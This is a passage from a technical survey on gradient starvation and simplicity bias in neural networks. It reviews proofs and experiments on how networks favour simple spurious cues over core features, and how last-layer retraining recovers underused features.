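The interaction disappears if all features are equally strong, or if each feature occurs in just one example. Starvation therefore needs unequal strengths and some overlap. Theorem 2 uses the smallest case with both, which has two examples and two features. Example 1 consists mostly of feature 1, with a small amount −δ of feature 2. Example 2 consists mostly of feature 2, with a small amount δ of feature 1. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, strengthening it further lowers z₂*. The proof expands z₂* to first order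 in δ and shows that its derivative with respect to feature 1's strength is −δ times a quantity that is positive whenever s₁ is greater than s₂.

Pezeshki and colleagues also simulate a case with much more overlap, using 0.6 in place of δ and 0.8 in place of the number close to 1. They fix s₂ at 2 and raise s₁ from 2 to 6. Solving for the optimum with λ = 1 gives a response to feature 1 that rises from 1.46 to 3.62 and a response to feature 2 that falls from 0.21 to 0.16.

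### What the proof depends on

The definition of starvation refers to a finite optimum, which doesn't exist when a model can fit every example and is trained without weight decay. Cross-entropy loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so the responses grow without limit. In the (4y, y) example, the smaller feature's contribution eventually exceeds any fixed level, so whether it counts as starved depends on when training stops. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that separable data have no finite optimum, and they include weight decay in the loss they analyse. But they trained their Colored MNIST networks without it, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those networks.

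The equation for α reaches the same end point as gradient descent on the weights but by a different path, so it also does not describe the course of training. Theorem 2 is therefore about how much the finished network uses each feature. The linear example and the 2018 theorem more directly support the familiar account, in which the network learns the easy feature first and that feature uses up the signal.

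The effect in Theorem 2 is also proportional to δ, which is assumed to be small, so the proof establishes the direction of the effect but little about its size. It can't explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues learned nothing usable from 49 perfectly predictive features. Pezeshki and colleagues expect the same reasoning to extend to more than two features, but they do not prove it.

The assumption of a linearised network matters most for the claim that a complex feature "goes unlearned". In a linearised network, every feature exists from the start, and training only changes how heavily the output uses it. An ordinary network can learn a new shape detector or fail to learn one, and Theorem 2 does not cover either case. All the experiments in *Gradient Starvation* use networks outside the linearised regime, so they test its prediction there but do not extend the proof. Later proofs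 drop the assumption, including one in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026).

### Examples the cue gets wrong

The sign of δ determines which situations Theorem 2 covers. When δ is positive, the strong feature points to the correct label on both examples, and the weak one is slightly wrong on example 1. When δ is negative, the strong feature is wrong on example 2 and the weak one is right on both, as with a spurious cue and a reliable core feature. In that case, the derivative in the proof changes sign, so strengthening the cue raises the response to the core feature.

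The factor 1/(1 + e^m) explains why. A misleading cue lowers the margin of example 2, so that example supplies more signal, which favours the correct feature. In the case with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8, switching the sign keeps the response to feature 2 almost constant at 1.46 as s₁ rises from 2 to 6, so there is no longer starvation as defined.

The linear example changes in the same way if the larger feature is a cue that fails on 5% of the inputs, which are (−4y, y). The cue still dominates at first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this in a simplified network with separate parts for the cue and the core feature. The cue dominates if its strength times 2a − 1 exceeds the strength of the core feature, where a is the share of examples on which the cue agrees with the label. At 95% agreement the multiplier is 0.9,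 so the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. Under this condition, the expected loss on the majority group falls from the first step, while the loss on the minority group rises.

In the linear model, the cue's contribution cannot keep rising. Once the model fits the majority well, the majority's factor is close to zero, while the misclassified minority's factor is close to 1. At roughly t = 25, the model starts to classify the minority correctly. From then on, the cue's contribution settles near 1.5, while that of the smaller, reliable feature grows without limit. By this reasoning, a reliable feature should eventually outweigh a cue that sometimes fails.

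Yet when Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a linear cue that was wrong 5% of the time, the networks memorised the exceptions without learning a reliable feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a linear model simple enough to analyse (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023). Each input has a reliable feature that always gives the label, a cue ten times as large that is right 90% of the time, and 298 numbers that are just noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the cue is right only 10% of the time.

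After 50,000 passes through the training set, the training loss was around 10^−9, but test accuracy was still below chance. The model correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the cue was right and about 30% of those where it was wrong. The training examples that contradicted the cue had provided plenty of learning signal, but the model had used it to fit their noise, which doesn't help on new examples.

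Puli and colleagues explain this by the solution that gradient descent tends toward. On data that a linear model can separate, long training with cross-entropy approaches the max-margin classifier, which gives every example an output margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. A cue ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight for the same margin. If there are many noise inputs, the classifier can use them to fit the exceptions to the cue with small weights. Adding up the exceptions' noise patterns raises their margins in proportion to the number of inputs d, but changes the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d.

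They prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the reliable feature when the exceptions are few enough and both d and the cue are large enough. This can happen even with fewer weights than examples, as in their model, which has 300 weights and 1,000 examples. They report the same dependence on the cue in neural networks, and in linear models with a penalty on the size of the weights.

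Starvation and the max-margin preference are compatible. In the (4y, y) example, the weights keep a ratio of 4 to 1 throughout training, which is also the max-margin ratio. The two accounts predict different outcomes when a cue sometimes fails. In the model with two inputs, the exceptions supply the missing signal and the reliable feature catches up, as we would expect if a shortage of signal were the whole problem. With hundreds of noise inputs, the model can fit the exceptions without the reliable feature, and further training brings it closer to the solution that depends on the cue. Photographs contain many incidental details that could serve the same function as the noise inputs, so the max-margin account seems the better guide to datasets with a minority group.

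### When starvation helps

If new examples come from the same source as the training data, the cue that fitted the training set will keep working, and the features starved of signal will include accidental ones. Suppose one training photograph has a scratch on it. Once the model has a margin of 5 on that photograph, the scratch gets about 1% of the signal it would have had at the start, so the model barely memorises it. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that starvation protects networks from overfitting in this way. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had already suggested that it might help explain why large networks generalise as well as they do, while also making them miss rare but informative features.

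Neither group tested this directly, and there are reasons to think the protection is limited. It lasts only as long as the cue fits nearly all the examples. In the experiments with imperfect cues, the exceptions kept their signal and the models used it to memorise noise, so reliance on a simple cue and overfitting occurred together. Reducing starvation also did no visible harm on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A network trained with spectral decoupling, the remedy Pezeshki and colleagues propose, reached 92.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 92.8% without it.

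Patterns specific to a few examples can be useful. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) builds on an earlier result that memorised noise becomes harmful once it is strong enough. Its analysis finds that networks can also use some of what they memorise to classify data with many rare kinds of example. If learning common features keeps a network from learning these rare patterns, the network may lose accuracy even on test data that resemble its training data.

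### Other uses of the term

Some later work applies the term to much the same mechanism. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) studies networks that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images, which correspond to the two numbers in the (4y, y) example. It tracks the gradient that reaches the part of the network handling each kind. With one shared loss, the dominant input quickly reduces the joint error, and the gradient for the weaker input fades after an initial spike. Giving each kind of input its own training signal kept that gradient from fading.

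*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term "gradient starvation" more loosely to language models, where common, easy words dominate the gradient before the model has learned the rare, informative ones. These words are mostly separate predictions, each with its own error, so fitting an easy word does not reduce the error on a hard one. They compete for training time instead.

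Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, trace the problem to attention in the transformer, the architecture of current language models. A transformer's attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, and they add up to one. If almost all the weight is on surface marks such as an equals sign, the token that matters has a weight near zero. The gradient for the score that determines this weight is proportional to it, so the loss can be high while hardly any of the error signal reaches that score.

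Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on synthetic code and found that gradients for variable names stayed low early on, then surged as attention moved away from the surface marks. Accuracy rose sharply at about the same time. The suppression was temporary and did not depend on the model already answering correctly.

In reinforcement learning, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "gradient starvation" for a lack of contrast between rewards. If the answers a model samples for a question are all right or all wrong, comparing each reward with the group's average gives a signal of exactly zero. This happened in 69% of the groups of four they logged. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) uses the term in yet another way, for a training rule that gives almost no update to good answers that the current model has become unlikely to produce.

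## What has been proved for networks that build their own features?

For networks with one hidden layer, several groups have proved that gradient descent favours the simplest predictive feature even when training can change the network's internal features. The most complete proof, from 2026, shows that training from random weights produces a network whose output matches a shortcut on almost every input, including inputs where the shortcut is wrong. It applies only when the shortcut almost never fails, and only for a limited training time. Nobody seems to have a comparable proof for deeper networks.

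### What the linearised theory leaves out

A ReLU hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. In a linearised network the weights barely change during training, but ordinary training can change them until the unit responds to something useful.

In XOR, the label is whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label alone, so a network has to combine them. A linearised network has to rely on whatever combinations its random units happen to compute, whereas in an ordinary network some units can learn to detect the difference.

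In very wide networks, the scale of the starting weights largely decides whether training is linearised, usually called "lazy", or whether units learn from the data, usually called "rich". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, consider the rich case more relevant to practice.

### A head start for the linear input

Shah and colleagues proved the first of these results alongside their experiments. In their data, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first input equals the label. The second input is a 3-slab, which is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 at random for every positive one. Either of these two inputs alone determines the label. The other d − 2 inputs are random noise.

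The network has k hidden units with small random starting weights. Training changes only the hidden layer and leaves the output weights fixed. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the output margin. Its slope is −1 when m is below 1 and zero when m is above 1.

After a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. Each unit's weight on the linear input is then about 2/√k in size, while its weight on the slab is still about as small as at the start. The first weight is roughly √d times as large as the second. The result also holds for networks with many more units than inputs, so extra capacity does not help the network learn the slab.

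The proof compares the gradient updates to the two weights. When a unit is active on an example, the gradient changes each of its weights in proportion to the input times the label. For the linear input that product is always 1, so every such example moves the weight in the same direction. For the slab input the product is 0 on negative examples and equally often +1 and −1 on positive ones, so the updates cancel almost exactly. A small net update remains only if the unit already responds differently to +1 and −1, and at the start of training it barely does.

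Starvation does not cause the cancellation. The margins grow by about a quarter of the learning rate η at each step, and the theorem covers training only until just before they reach 1. Up to that point, the hinge loss has its full slope on every example, yet the network still fails to learn the slab.

For the same reason, the theorem describes an early preference and does not show that the network never learns the slab. If all the margins later passed 1, the gradient of the hinge loss would be zero and the slab would stay unlearned, but the theorem does not cover this case.

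### One direction out of many

Morwani and colleagues studied networks at the end of training instead. They define a form of simplicity bias without having to name the features. A network has it if a few directions in the input determine its output, while the remaining directions contain enough information for another model to classify well. They test for it by swapping the components along these directions between examples, much as Shah and colleagues shuffled single features.

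The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent of each other once the label is known. One input separates the classes with a single threshold. No other input can, because in each of them negative examples can take the value 0 while positive examples can take both −1 and +1. At least one of these other inputs still predicts the label perfectly through a nonlinear rule, and any number of them can.

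The network is infinitely wide, starts in the rich regime and trains on cross-entropy. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network ends up with only two kinds of unit, both of which depend only on the linear input. One pushes the output up when that input is positive, and the other pushes it down when it is negative.

Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach, which shows that if such a network converges, it converges to the classifier with the largest output margin for a given size of weights. They then show that this classifier uses only the linear input. Roughly, a classifier's margin is its smallest margin on any example, and weight on a slab-like input raises the margin of some positive examples while lowering that of others. The same weight on the linear input raises the margin of every example. A classifier with the largest margin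 in the input would also use the slab-like inputs.

The bias does not seem to require networks to build their own features. Morwani and colleagues also prove a version for the lazy regime, where networks do not build their own features, on a narrower dataset whose linear input is at least 7 times as large as the others. The largest-margin classifier in that regime predicts the same label whatever values the other inputs take.

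They checked the idea on photographs by training a small network with 100 hidden units on the features of a frozen, pretrained image network. The table shows the small network's accuracy when they swapped different parts of those features between images. Imagenette is a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs.

| Data | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Everything else swapped | Only those directions swapped |
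|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

A handful of the 2,048 directions account for most of the accuracy. The rest still have some effect, since swapping them changed the logits by 25% to 39%. It is also unclear what the directions represent. The three for Waterbirds could mix bird and background, so this test cannot show whether the network relies on the spurious feature.

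### Data that no straight cut separates

Both proofs require a feature that linearly separates the classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) drops that requirement for two-layer networks with very small starting weights, trained on cross-entropy loss with infinitely small steps.

When the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero on every example, so the gradient scales every example by the same factor, 0.5. Each unit then grows independently of the others, at a rate that depends only on the direction of its input weights. The rate is half the average of the unit's activation times the label. Because the growth is exponential, the units with the highest rates become far larger than all the others in the limit of small starting weights.

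The number of winning directions depends on the data, not on the number of units, so a very wide network behaves like a small one. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that this remains true until the weights reach an ordinary size. They call a network simple when a few directions account for its behaviour.

The analysis follows training to its end only for a specific dataset, in which positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the first two inputs and negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1), an XOR pattern. The winning directions are the four cluster centres. If a network with four units converges to the symmetric solution, then any sufficiently wide network converges to the same function and drops everything else. There is a proof that the four-unit network reaches perfect accuracy, but the evidence that it converges to the symmetric solution comes mainly from simulations. In a separate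 run with 4,096 units, almost all the units ended up pointing in one of the four directions.

The theorem shows that the network keeps only what it learned early, but not that it discards a useful complex feature, so it is limited evidence for harmful simplicity bias. Under the symmetry conditions on the data, the remaining inputs take the same values in both classes, so they do not predict the label and ignoring them does no harm.

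Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the second possibility on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, where each digit always accompanies the same class of photo. They trained a ResNet-18 with starting weights 32 times smaller than usual. At intervals during training, they fitted a new linear classifier to its last-layer features to predict the photo's class, using images where digit and photo were unrelated. The classifier's accuracy never exceeded about 45%, whereas the same network trained on photos alone reached about 90%.

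Between epochs 64 and 256, the new classifier's accuracy fell by about 8%. Without the penalty on large weights, accuracy no longer fell, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times larger. This suggests that information about the photo had become very weak relative to information about the digit but had not disappeared.

### How much signal an imperfect shortcut leaves

None of these theorems covers a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, study that case using features whose difficulty they can set exactly. Each input is a string of bits. The core feature, which always gives the label, is the parity of c of the bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The spurious feature is the parity of a smaller number s of other bits, and it disagrees with the label on a fraction λ of the examples.

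Qiu and colleagues calculate the first gradient step and find that adding two bits to a parity shrinks the gradient on the weights for its bits by a factor proportional to the total number of inputs. The spurious feature therefore gets a much larger gradient at first unless λ is close to one half. Their proof that the network goes on to learn the spurious feature covers only training one layer at a time.

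They then ask what happens to the core feature once the network has learned the spurious one as well as possible. The best logit from the spurious feature alone has size log((1 − λ)/λ), which makes the network exactly as confident as the feature is reliable. The signal factor 1/(1 + e^m) is then λ for each majority example and 1 − λ for each minority example. Averaged over the data it is

(1 − λ)·λ + λ·(1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ).

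The factor was 1/2 at the start of training, so the gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the spurious correlation.

| Share of examples where the spurious feature is wrong | Logit from the spurious feature alone | Signal left for the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 75% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 36% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 19% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.4% |

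This is gradient starvation in a network that builds its own features, and its size is known exactly. The network gets each exception so badly wrong that the exceptions together supply as much signal as the whole majority. The signal disappears completely only when there are no exceptions, as in the standard MNIST-CIFAR images.

We would therefore expect an imperfect shortcut to slow the learning of the core feature without stopping it. In experiments, a two-layer network of 100 units with an unlimited supply of fresh examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious one was right 99% of the time. The delay was small until the spurious correlation passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a noticeable delay.

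The units split into two groups, one that responded to the spurious bits and one that responded to the core bits. The spurious group mostly kept its role after the network had come to rely on the core feature, and its weights stayed large when the correlation was strong. The spurious contribution to the logit that minimises the loss depends on the core feature's contribution, γ. For λ = 10%, it is 2.2 when γ is zero and falls towards 1.1 as γ grows. (Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero, but minimising the loss they give leads to half the starting value.) The linear model with two inputs and an imperfect cue also kept a contribution from the cue.

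A network can also learn the spurious and core features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this with "staircase" features, which a network can learn in stages, each easier once it has learned the previous one. They consider staircases closer to real data than parities.

Each step of the calculation assumes that the network has already reached a particular state, for example that one part has learned the spurious feature perfectly while the rest still outputs nothing. They acknowledge that they do not prove training reaches these states.

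### XOR with a one-input shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* closes that gap for one dataset. In it, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse two-layer networks without linearisation. Both layers are trained together by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on cross-entropy (up to a constant factor).

Every example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a share λ of the examples. The other d − 3 inputs are random. Each training step uses a new batch of examples.

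Glasgow had shown that the same kind of network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples when the data contain no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that a shortcut prevents this. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes small starting weights, large batches and a λ much smaller than 1/log d. With probability close to 1, after roughly log(d)/η steps, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 100% and minority accuracy to zero, which is worse than guessing, because the network follows the shortcut.

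The proof divides training into three phases.

**Sign alignment.** A hidden unit helps the network use the shortcut x₃ if its weight on x₃ has the same sign as its output weight. With random starting weights, the signs differ in about half the units. Since x₃ usually agrees with the label, the gradient pushes each unit's weight on x₃ towards the sign of its output weight. The signs match in all units after about √(log d / d)/η steps, which is a very short time when d is large.

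The shortcut weight now grows exponentially. Each step adds about η times its current size plus a fixed amount ηθ, where θ is the size of the starting weights. The weights in the XOR direction can also compound, but their fixed amount is smaller by a factor of about √d. This is because neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label alone, so training pushes a unit towards XOR only to the extent that its weights already point that way, which for a random unit is only about θ/√d. After about log(log d)/η steps, the sign of the output matches x₃ on almost every input.

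**Suppression.** Most of training happens in this last phase. The output margins of the majority examples gather around some positive value γ, and those of the minority around −γ. The shortcut weights then grow at a rate of about

η · [1/(1 + e^γ) − λ].

The first term is the signal a majority example still supplies, and the second is the opposing signal from the exceptions. As γ rises, the growth slows, but it stays positive as long as the majority signal exceeds λ. The growth rate of the XOR weights is at most about η·e^(−γ) times the square of the largest shortcut weight, plus a very small term. This bound shrinks as the shortcut gets stronger, so the XOR weights barely change.

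The formula also explains the condition on λ. The majority signal must stay larger than λ, the share of exceptions, or the shortcut weights would stop growing. Training in the theorem ends when the margin γ is about log(log d), and by then the majority signal has fallen to about 1/log d. If d is one million, log d is about 14, so the signal drops to about 7% and the margin is only about 2.6. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this condition only in the last phase, and the first two phases work for any fixed λ below one half.

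The theorem shows that the network has not learned XOR by the time it would have without the shortcut, and that the minority share needed for this shrinks slowly as the number of inputs grows. It doesn't show that the network never learns XOR.

### When the exceptions don't vanish

When a fixed share λ of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut's growth stalls once the majority signal equals λ, at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ). This margin is also the logit of Qiu and colleagues' best spurious predictor. The average signal at that point is again 2λ(1 − λ), so the learning signal left for the harder feature is the same in both analyses.

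LaBonte and Muthukumar use a simplified model of a single unit to estimate how long it then takes to learn the harder feature. The unit's XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ) and eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, the formula gives a crossing time of about 13/η steps for a 10% minority and 59/η steps for a 1% minority. The crossing time goes to infinity as the minority shrinks to zero.

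The formula is less reliable when the shortcut is weak. The rate goes to zero as λ approaches one half, which would mean that a network learns XOR extremely slowly when the shortcut carries no information. Glasgow's result contradicts this. The model ties the unit's output weight to its shortcut weight, so nothing in the model drives XOR learning once the shortcut is useless.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations support the general idea. With 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and a large enough minority share, several units learned XOR at around step 500. The shortcut weights rose and then fell, and the margins on minority examples became positive. The network split into one group of units for XOR and another for the shortcut, and it never fully dropped the shortcut. The XOR group was larger when there were more minority examples. These results match what Qiu and colleagues saw with parities,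 but LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence preliminary and expect a full proof to need new techniques.

### Where starvation comes in

In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, and in the first two phases of the XOR proof, the network learns the easy feature faster while every example still contributes nearly its full gradient signal, so starvation can't be the cause. The easy feature is learned faster because a feature that correlates with the label on its own gives randomly initialized units a consistent push, while a feature that needs several inputs or a nonlinear boundary gives them almost none.

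Gradient starvation explains why the shortcut keeps its lead over the XOR feature. Without the shortcut, the XOR weights start slowly but still grow large within about log(d)/η steps, so a slow start alone would not keep them small. In the proof, they stay small because the shortcut already fits the majority examples, which then contribute little gradient.

Starvation depends on the loss function. It would be sudden and total with the hinge loss, but with cross-entropy some gradient signal always remains. Morwani and colleagues' theorem depends on this remaining signal, which drives the network towards the largest output margin over unlimited training time. In their setting, the complex features still end up with no share of the output, so a shortage of signal is not the reason, and more training would not bring those features back.

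Qiu and colleagues' experiments and the XOR theorem both use fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions. None of the proofs in this section covers a fixed training set, where a network can memorise the exceptions, as in Shah and colleagues' noisy-cue experiment. Training on a fixed set is probably the most common case in practice.

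## Is the complex feature never learned, or learned and then outvoted?

Both happen, under fairly clear conditions. If a network starts from pretrained weights, or if the simple cue fails on some training examples, the network usually represents the complex feature but gives it too little weight in the final layer. Refitting that layer alone recovers most of the lost accuracy. If a network starts from random weights and the cue never fails, there is often little sign that it learned the complex feature. Most of the evidence for outvoting comes from networks that had already learned something like the complex feature on other data, so it is weaker than it looks.

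### Two networks with the same outputs

A typical classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, called internal features. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the logit.

Suppose the inputs are coloured shapes and colour always agrees with the label. Network A has one feature that tracks colour, with a weight of 5, and one that tracks shape, with a weight of 0. Network B has the same colour feature with the same weight, but its second feature is noise, also with a weight of 0. The two networks give the same logit for every image, so neither shuffling the shapes nor any other test of the outputs can distinguish them.

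Refitting the final layer can tell the two networks apart. In last-layer retraining, researchers freeze the rest of the network and fit a new final layer on images where colour and label are unrelated. Network A's new layer puts its weight on shape and classifies the images correctly, while network B's does no better than guessing. A linear probe works the same way, except that it can read any layer and predict any property of the input. The accuracy of the new layer or probe shows how well the feature can be decoded.

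High decoding accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned the feature during training. Even random weights preserve some information about the input, and pretrained weights preserve a lot. The useful comparison is with a network that was never trained on a task where the feature helps.

Low decoding accuracy doesn't prove that the feature is absent either, because a linear classifier can miss a feature that the network encodes nonlinearly or only in earlier layers. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that core and spurious features are easier to separate before an image network averages its features over the whole picture, which it does before the final layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes that last-layer retraining does not fully capture a network's ability to use core features.

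### Decoding the lower half of a domino

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the best-known decoding experiments on their Dominoes images, which show a 0 or 1 above a second image. Depending on the version, the second image is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on each version. When the upper digit always agreed with the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature.

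They then fitted a new classifier to the networks' internal features, using equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of upper and lower half. When the upper digit agreed with the label on 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained on the lower halves alone. At 100% agreement, it still reached 99% accuracy when the lower half showed a digit and scored high when it showed clothing, but it did much worse when it showed a photo.

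A control experiment weakens the result at 100% agreement. The control network was trained only on the upper digits, so its training gave it no reason to learn the lower images. Decoding the lower images from its features still gave 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photos. Networks trained on whole dominoes at 100% agreement did about the same as this control on clothing and photos. Only the lower digits, at 99% against 92.5%, give clear evidence that a network learned the complex feature when the simple cue always predicted the label.

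With 1% or 5% exceptions, decoding did better than the control for all three kinds of lower half. This fits Qiu and colleagues' calculation that even rare exceptions preserve some learning signal for the core feature.

Experiments with coloured digits show the same pattern in finer steps. Kirichenko and colleagues used five classes, each a pair of digits, and paired each class with a usual colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

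| Share of training images with the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Up to 95%, nearly all the damage was in the final layer. Above 95%, some was also in the internal features. The 77.3% is far above the 20% expected from guessing, but Kirichenko and colleagues report no control for this dataset, so it's unclear how much of it the network learned and how much any similar network would have passed on.

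### Separate contributions on Waterbirds

For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They tested it on ordinary images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
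|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Removing the background at test time restored the accuracy without refitting. The networks had therefore learned the features needed to recognise the birds, even when no training image showed a bird on the wrong background. The logit for a complete picture was also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. "Outvoted" is almost literally true here, since the network computes the two contributions nearly independently and the larger one determines the prediction.

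It's less clear that the network relies on the background because it is simpler. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background, it relied on the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% with the birds removed. In a pretrained network, whichever feature is spurious seems to interfere with the other, so Waterbirds is a weaker test of simplicity bias than people often assume.

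Retraining only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, using only about 500 images, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The main competitor, group DRO, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. It minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst and needs group labels for the whole training set. Retraining lowered average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the spurious feature had been helping on the common cases.

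In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO outperforms standard training because it learns better internal features. They refitted the final layers of networks trained both ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% with standard training and 90% with group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat standard training by more than 1–2% once both had new final layers. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their final layers were already close to optimal.

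Other training choices affected the final layer in the same way. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting the final layer, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. On several datasets, the worst-group accuracy of group-robust methods fell late in training, but refitting the final layer restored it.

Izmailov and colleagues ran all of these comparisons on pretrained networks. The results show that group-robust training adds little to features that are already good, but they don't show whether the same holds for a network that has to learn the core feature from scratch.

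### What the pretrained network already had

ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so a network pretrained on it can tell birds apart before it is trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying the network's initial weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining.

| Starting weights and training | Waterbirds before | Waterbirds after | CelebA before | CelebA after |
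|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, then trained on the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Random weights, then trained on the dataset | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, only the final layer fitted | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, almost all of the useful features came from pretraining. The ImageNet features reached 88.7% without any training on Waterbirds, and training on it added about 4 points. A network that started from random weights reached only 53.9% after retraining, hardly better than guessing between two classes. Izmailov and colleagues found that a larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, scored 94% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after it. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

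The poor result from random weights doesn't show that the background starved the bird features. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this is too few to learn a good image network from scratch. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same number of bird images, with backgrounds unrelated to the type of bird.

CelebA is better evidence for outvoting. The network trained from random weights went from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new final layer, so it had learned to recognise hair colour from CelebA itself. But being female is only weak evidence of hair colour, so a network that used only gender would make many mistakes. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed every blond man from a pretrained network's training data, a new final layer still raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%. Hair colour is also arguably the simpler of the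 two features. CelebA therefore shows that a network can learn a core feature and underuse it, but not that a network can learn a complex feature when a simple cue is always right.

Networks trained on ImageNet itself give a mixed answer. Researchers have shown such networks images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues tested followed the shape on 21.4% of those images. They refitted its final layer on a version of ImageNet without the natural textures, and the share rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on that version gave 81.4%. The final layer accounts for some of the preference for texture, but most of it seems to come from the features underneath. (Better use of shape also had a price. Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% after refitting.)

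### Core features that are noisier than the cue

In Dominoes and Waterbirds, the core feature always predicts the label in training, while the spurious one sometimes fails. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) asked what happens when the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one, for example because annotators made mistakes.

They analyse a linear network with one hidden layer that predicts a number y. The core feature determines y up to some random noise with standard deviation η_core. The spurious feature equals y plus noise with standard deviation η_spu during training, and is pure noise at test time. The predictor with the lowest training error splits its reliance between the two features, and the share that goes to the core feature is

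α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²).

If the core noise is half as large as the spurious noise, α is 0.8. If it is twice as large, α is 0.2.

Suppose the network has a single hidden unit, which outputs α times the core feature plus 1 − α times the spurious one. Last-layer retraining can only multiply this output by a constant. Multiplying by 1/α gives the core feature its full weight of 1, but it also gives the spurious feature a weight of (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.8 that weight is 0.25, so the noise from the spurious feature does little harm, but with α = 0.2 it is 4.

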